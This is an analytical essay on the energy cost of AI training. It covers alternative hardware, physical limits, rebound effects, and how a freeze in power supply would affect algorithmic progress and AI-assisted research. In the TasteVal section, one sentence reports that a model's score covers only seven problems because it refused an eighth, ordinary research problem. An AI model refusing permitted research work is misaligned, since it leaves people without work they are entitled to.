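Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain more directly. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses, or spikes, only when their input crosses a threshold, and use little power otherwise. *The physics of novel computation* (Perkowitz, 2026) includes these chips among physics-inspired approaches.

Training these networks is difficult because a spike is all or nothing. A small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, so it gives no useful gradient. Researchers can treat the spike as a smooth curve during training, but this method uses backpropagation, usually on GPUs. They can also use local rules that strengthen or weaken a connection according to the timing of the spikes on either side, but these rules have not matched backpropagation on large tasks. There seems to be no published measurement comparing the energy used to train a large language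 model on a neuromorphic chip and on a GPU.

### Analog in-memory training

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny component in a grid. Inputs arrive as voltages, and the current through each component equals voltage times conductance. A shared wire adds the currents. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts and conductances of 3 and 4 microsiemens, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 microampere, the result of two multiplications and an addition. The weights stay in place, so the chip doesn't use energy fetching them from memory. Earlier studies found that multiplying this way could be tens to hundreds of times as efficient as on digital chips.

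Training needs more precision than analog hardware easily provides, because the weight changes from different examples largely cancel out. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, give the example of +10.0 and −9.9, which add up to only 0.1. A 1% error in the first number would be as large as the sum. They therefore used analog arithmetic for the forward pass and for carrying errors back, but calculated the weight changes digitally. This leaves a third of the arithmetic on digital hardware, so even if the analog part used no energy, the energy for arithmetic would fall only by a factor of three.

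Wu and colleagues trained language models with up to 123.6 million parameters in a simulation of analog hardware based on measurements of real components. Loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate as in digital training but stayed higher throughout. In one test, it was 4.87, compared with 4.55 for digital training. At the measured rate, an analog model would need to be about a third larger to match the digital model's loss, and would take about 1.8 times the training compute if its training data grew in proportion. The simulation leaves out the energy used by the circuits that convert signals between analog and digital form, so it does not show any energy saving.

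Simpler components make training harder. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) tested a training method on simulated components that can hold only four different values. The method trained a model with about 10.65 million parameters to a loss of 2.597, slightly better than the 2.614 of the best earlier analog method. The comparison did not include a digital model.

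### Thermodynamic computing

Ordinary chips use enough power to keep random electrical noise from changing their results. Thermodynamic computers use this noise to calculate. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) explains why these computers suit diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) presents a mathematical model, not a working device, in which training sets the strength of the connections between noisy components so that their natural motion turns noise into structured data.

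The claimed energy savings are very large. *Thermodynamic Diffusion Inference with Minimal Digital Conditioning* (2026) calculates a theoretical saving of about 10 million times. *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that engineers expect a thousandfold saving from an image generator based on a new type of physical computing. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) puts the saving at over 100 times for transformer-like models on the company's Z1 chip.

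All three figures are for inference, and none comes from an independent measurement of a large commercial model. Extropic is also exploring systems that divide the work between its chips and GPUs. If the GPUs still used a quarter of the original energy, the whole system could be at most four times as efficient, however efficient the new chips were.

### The physical floor

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, express the same limit as 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less energy, but it would need a constant supply of blank memory, which also takes energy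 to prepare.

Conventional transistors reach other limits before Landauer's. A chip sends a bit by charging a wire, and one micrometre of wire typically has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads. Charging it to 0.7 volts stores about 5 × 10^−17 joules, 17,000 times Landauer's limit. Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter. But at room temperature, an ordinary transistor needs a voltage change of at least 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so if the voltage is too low, transistors that are switched off leak too much current.

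Today's systems are far from Landauer's limit. The 10^26 FLOP run in the earlier example performs 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, so each useful FLOP takes 4 × 10^−12 joules, about 1.4 billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. However, an ordinary chip erases many bits per FLOP. If it erased a thousand, the gap would be a factor of 1.4 million, which would still take about 40 years to close if chip efficiency kept improving 1.4-fold a year. Landauer's limit will therefore not hold back AI this decade.

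Chen and colleagues set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, using better models as well as better hardware. That would require efficiency to double every year. If chip efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, chips alone would provide a 29-fold gain over the decade.

### The comparison with a 20-watt brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Takahashi and Hayashi describe it as orders of magnitude more efficient than AI. The size of the gap depends heavily on what the comparison includes.

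A chatbot may use no more energy than a person to write a short reply. By Ostrovsky's figure, a chatbot's reply takes 0.6 watt-hours, which would power a brain for about two minutes, or a whole person at 100 watts for 22 seconds, and many people would take longer to write a good answer.

Much of the brain's energy advantage in learning seems to come from needing less data rather than from more efficient hardware. The brain uses about 3.5 MWh over 20 years, while the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 used roughly 3,900 MWh, about 1,100 times as much. But a person who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 146 million words, and DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. The model's training therefore used far less energy per word. The comparison is rough because the brain also learns from sight, touch and movement.

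The 3.5 MWh also leaves out the energy used by the body, parents and teachers, and the evolution that shaped the brain. And developers can copy a trained model, whereas every person has to learn separately. If 100 million people used Grok 4, its estimated 0.31 TWh of training energy would come to about 3 kWh per person, roughly what one brain uses in a week.

### Prospects within two years

| Method | Largest training task | Result against backpropagation | Evidence on energy |
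|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | Small image classifiers | Similar accuracy | Measured: 3 to 10 times as much |
| Mono-Forward | Small image classifiers | Slightly higher accuracy | Measured: from 41% less to 10% more |
| Local learning with a shared output layer | Language model with 2 billion parameters | Perplexity 3% higher | Speed and memory only |
| Equilibrium propagation | Classifier for 1,000 types of image | Error of 13.2% instead of 12.2% | None for hardware; simulated on GPUs |
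| Analog in-memory training | Language model with 123.6 million parameters | Higher loss | None; simulated, without converter energy |

Local learning is the most likely of these to matter within two years, because it runs on chips that developers already own. But the largest run by Yin and colleagues took about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took nearly three million times as much. They have not tested mixture-of-experts models, long inputs or post-training. A leading developer would have to risk an expensive run on a method that currently takes more FLOP to produce a slightly worse model. It might take that risk if memory or slow links between sites were a serious problem, but probably not to save electricity.

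New hardware will take longer. Normal Computing has produced a first thermodynamic chip, CN101, described in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), an article from the British research agency ARIA. The company plans a chip for advanced video generation in late 2027 or early 2028, but generating video is a different task from training a large language model. In July, Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to help the company move from "working prototype to production scale". Even if such chips work as promised, manufacturers still have to produce them in large numbers, and developers need software that can train large models on them.

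Digital chips will also keep improving. OpenAI reports that its new Jalapeño chip offers a better combination of speed and performance per watt than the other chips it tested. At the usual rate of improvement, leading digital chips will be about twice as efficient in two years, so an alternative that halves energy use today would have no advantage by the time it reached the market. Thermodynamic chips could still reduce the electricity used for some kinds of inference if independent tests confirm the much larger savings claimed for them. However, none of the new hardware is likely to train a leading model by the end of 2028.

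## Whether efficient training relieves an energy limit

A developer could use a training method that needs half the electricity either to train the same model with less electricity or to train a better model with the same amount. Only the first would ease the strain on the grid, but the second would be enough to keep AI improving.

Even if every developer chose to save electricity, growth in AI use would soon cancel the saving. If training takes 20–35% of AI servers' power, as Smith and colleagues assume, halving the energy used for training would cut AI's electricity use by 10–18%. If the consumption of AI-focused data centres kept growing at its 2025 rate of 50% a year, it would return to its old level in three to six months.

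### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the rise in use that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as engines became more efficient, because cheaper power gave industry more uses for it. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes him as calling it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect efficiency to reduce coal use. Economists call the rebound effect Jevons' paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving.

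The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor e and the price of computation falls by the same factor. If the elasticity is n, people buy e^n times as much computation, and each unit takes 1/e of the energy:

**change in energy use = e^n ÷ e = e^(n − 1)**

The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles.

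| Elasticity | Computation | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00× | 0.50× |
| 0.5 | 1.41× | 0.71× |
| 1 | 2.00× | 1.00× |
| 1.5 | 2.83× | 1.41× |

A developer that wants only one model has an elasticity of zero and keeps the whole energy saving. A developer that always spends the same budget on training has an elasticity of one, so when efficiency doubles, it buys twice the computation and uses as much energy as before. A developer that raises its budget because training has become cheaper has an elasticity above one.

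The formula assumes that the price of computation falls as fast as its energy use. This is roughly true of methods that save FLOP, because the developer also needs fewer chips. But some methods, such as slowing down chips that would otherwise finish early and wait for others, save only electricity. Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large data centre at $50 per megawatt-hour, so halving electricity use makes computation only 3.5% cheaper. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people would buy about 5% more computation, and energy use would still fall by 47%.

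When electricity is limited, developers use any they save for other work, so total use stays at the amount suppliers can deliver. Greater efficiency ends the shortage only if it reduces how much electricity developers want. Suppose they want 20% more than they can get. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1.44-fold gain in efficiency closes the gap, but with an elasticity of 1.5, doubling efficiency widens it to 70%.

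### Have developers reinvested their savings?

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies Jevons' paradox to AI and disputes a 2022 prediction that the carbon footprint of training would "plateau, then shrink" as models and chips became more efficient. In 2024 Google reported that its emissions had risen by 48% since 2019, mainly because its data centres used more energy, and Microsoft reported a rise of 29% since 2020. Google has since said that it cut the energy used for a typical Gemini text prompt 33-fold in a year. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), Google has also warned that AI's growing energy demand may make the company's emissions harder to reduce.

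These figures show that efficiency and consumption rose together, but not that one caused the other. Better models and heavy investment would have increased demand anyway, and consumption might have been even higher without the savings. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers will use even a 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. That prediction depends on elastic demand, which the paper names as a condition for rebound.

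Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied sales of tokens to software developers and companies through the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Several providers often sell access to the same model, and their prices change from day to day. When a provider cut its price by 1%, its sales rose by slightly more than 1%. Some of the increase came from customers switching from other providers, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. The researchers conclude that there is little scope for Jevons' paradox in the short run.

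Demand could respond more strongly over several years, because companies need time to build new products around cheaper AI. Customers also seem to spend much of the saving on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, while the average price customers paid per token had barely changed.

Two other studies give mixed evidence. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, describes overall demand as inelastic, but finds that people used some cheap, fast models for so many more tasks that total token use rose sharply. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' average token use per request rose from 41,000 in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. Its estimates of the effect of price alone on tokens per request were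 mixed, with some negative and others positive.

All of this evidence concerns inference. The evidence on training is weaker and comes mainly from Newkirk and colleagues, who observe that developers have so far used efficiency gains to train larger models.

Past rebound also does not prove future rebound. Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who study the energy use of computing, point out that similar warnings during the dot-com boom proved wrong because analysts underestimated efficiency gains. Between 2010 and 2018, data-centre computing grew 6.5-fold while its electricity use rose only 6%. If cheaper computing caused all of that growth, the formula above gives an elasticity of about 1.03. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, so the true figure was probably lower. Luccioni and colleagues accept the historical point but reply that AI need not follow the same path.

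### If power stopped growing

Suppose AI developers could get no more power. They could still replace old chips with more efficient ones, raising FLOP per joule 1.4-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also improved threefold a year, which is within the wide range of estimates, effective compute would grow 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year. With the same algorithmic progress, it would grow 13.5-fold a year if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold.

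Frozen power would slow AI progress by less than the gap between 4.2 and 13.5 suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen by a nearly constant amount each time training compute is multiplied by the same factor. The time needed to multiply effective compute by a given factor is therefore a better measure of progress. A 13.5-fold increase takes one year on the recent trend and would take about 22 months with frozen power, so AI would improve at about 55% of its recent speed.

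A developer with a fixed power supply still has to keep buying chips, at roughly $15 billion per GW of servers. If it starts with all-new chips and replaces a fifth of them each year, it gains only 8% more computation in the first year and 18% in the second, and doesn't reach the full 40% a year until the fifth. If it replaces no chips, all further gains have to come from algorithms and other software.

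### Do better algorithms need more computation?

The threefold gain from algorithms might not continue during a freeze, because researchers need computation to run experiments that lead to better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models this dependence. The main version of its model assumes that computation for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research and that ideas become harder to find over time. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of computation, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

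If power stopped growing, computation would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold, or 22% as fast on a logarithmic scale. The annual gain from algorithms would fall from 3-fold to about 1.3-fold, and effective compute would grow only 1.8-fold a year. The full slowdown would come after a delay, because algorithmic progress takes time to settle at its new rate.

An appendix to the same paper adds human researchers to the model. With them included, algorithms would improve about 1.8-fold a year if labour and computation matter equally and the workforce keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, which is about how fast staff numbers at leading developers have grown recently.

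| Scenario | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 13.5-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 3.0× | 13.5× | 1 year |
| Frozen power, algorithms unaffected | 3.0× | 4.2× | 1.8 years |
| Frozen power, algorithms depend equally on labour and computation | 1.8× | 2.5× | 2.9 years |
| Frozen power, algorithms depend on computation alone | 1.3× | 1.8× | 4.5 years |

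In every scenario with frozen power, progress slows but does not stop. The paper also applies its model to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Systems that complete such tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than on the current trend.

It is an open question whether researchers can make up for missing computation by choosing experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour. If the elasticity is above one, extra labour can largely replace missing computation, but if it is below one, a shortage of computation eventually limits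 research however many researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu reached opposite conclusions from two models about whether research labour can replace computation. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages over the period they studied, and companies used far more of it per employee. On these figures alone, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which would make labour and computation good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those became more expensive as models grew. In the second model, which allows for this, the estimated elasticity was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

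The result that looks worse for research is less worrying if power is frozen. The model behind it assumes that progress depends on how many near-full-size experiments a developer can run, which is the ratio of research compute to training compute. If a freeze slowed both equally, that ratio would not change.

The data are too weak to choose between the models. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. Based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not change the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that shifted over time would. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.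 They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives a reason for optimism. He estimated the computation behind the original papers for 36 innovations used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible with the computing speed of eight H100s, which draw about 12 kW by EPRI's figure. Nine needed almost no training because they do the same mathematics more efficiently.

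The researchers used more computation than Barnett counted, because published papers leave out failed experiments and many later tests on larger models. They could probably have managed with less, so the figures don't measure how much the innovations required. Among innovations that used substantial computation, the amount used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. If researchers needed that much, a developer whose computation grew only 1.4-fold a year would have to reduce the number of such projects by about 45% each year. But they may have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips. Even if the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, or 1.5 MW, a tiny fraction of the power used by a gigawatt-scale site.

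A better algorithm may also need a larger training run before it is useful, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If training compute is 100 arbitrary units, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until training compute grows. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how a power freeze could stop progress even if researchers kept finding better algorithms.

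### AI systems that choose experiments

AI systems could reduce the need for computation by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resistant to hostile prompts. Each AI system chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours per attempt. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits, and the study compared each AI system with the best human attempt.

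Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3 times the efficiency, it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match a result that took an expert 40. The score covers seven problems because the model refused an eighth.

If power stayed fixed, computation for experiments would fall behind its recent trend by a factor of 4.5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.2 each year. A single 2.3-fold gain would offset less than nine months of this shortfall. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, a 16-fold gain per year. If that rate continued in real AI research, efficiency would grow much faster than the shortfall.

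There are good reasons to doubt that it would. TasteVal's problems fit on one chip and have quick, reliable scores, unlike much research on leading models. When the researchers hid the scoring method in four problems, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by half or more, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. The quality of the final results has also improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months.

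None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most followed known recipes or combined published methods. The same was true of the human submissions, so TasteVal may not require invention. If a power freeze made further progress depend on new ideas, the test would give little indication of whether AI systems could supply them.

Better experiments do not necessarily save electricity either. At 1.3 to 1.5 kW per chip, saving 23 GPU-hours saves about 30 kWh. The study's limit on GPU time does not cover the electricity used to run the AI models themselves. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. Renting the H100 accounted for at most $100 of that, so most of the money went on inference.

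Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in computation if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, that is about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. They expect the effect to grow as models improve.

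### Does scarcity encourage efficiency?

A power shortage gives developers a strong reason to save electricity. Electricity normally costs them about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while Anthropic's revenue of up to $34 billion a year per GW of capacity works out to about $3.90 per kilowatt-hour. For a developer with idle chips and waiting customers, saving a kilowatt-hour could therefore be worth almost 80 times its price.

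Chinese developers offer a partial test of whether scarcity leads to better methods. They have plenty of electricity, but American export controls restrict their access to leading chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better algorithms can bring a developer with limited hardware close to the leading models. Five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work.

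*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese models, and attributes it to mixture-of-experts designs rather than cheaper computation. But in the matched comparison by Tian and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts design needed only about a seventh of the FLOP, so most of the gap probably has other causes, such as smaller training runs or unreported costs.

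Chinese models remain behind the best American ones. In Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, the leading Chinese model on 6 October 2026 was Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, with 55%, compared with 69% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But MiMo scored about the same as Grok 4.7 from SpaceXAI, which owns the data centre with the most power in the world. The index cannot show how much of MiMo's score came from more efficient methods and how much from learning from the outputs of American models.

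Companies with plenty of chips also work hard on efficiency. NVIDIA developed 4-bit training and uses mixture-of-experts designs in its own models, and Google developed DiLoCo. Lu describes DeepSeek-V3 as a response to the rising cost of scaling, which every leading developer faces. Scarcity may speed up the search for efficient methods, but developers have not left many easy savings unused.

Some methods would also help with a shortage of power but not with a shortage of chips. A developer short of power may do better running more chips slowly, whereas one short of chips wants to run each chip as fast as possible. Algorithms that need fewer FLOP help in both cases, so the Chinese experience is most relevant to research on those algorithms.
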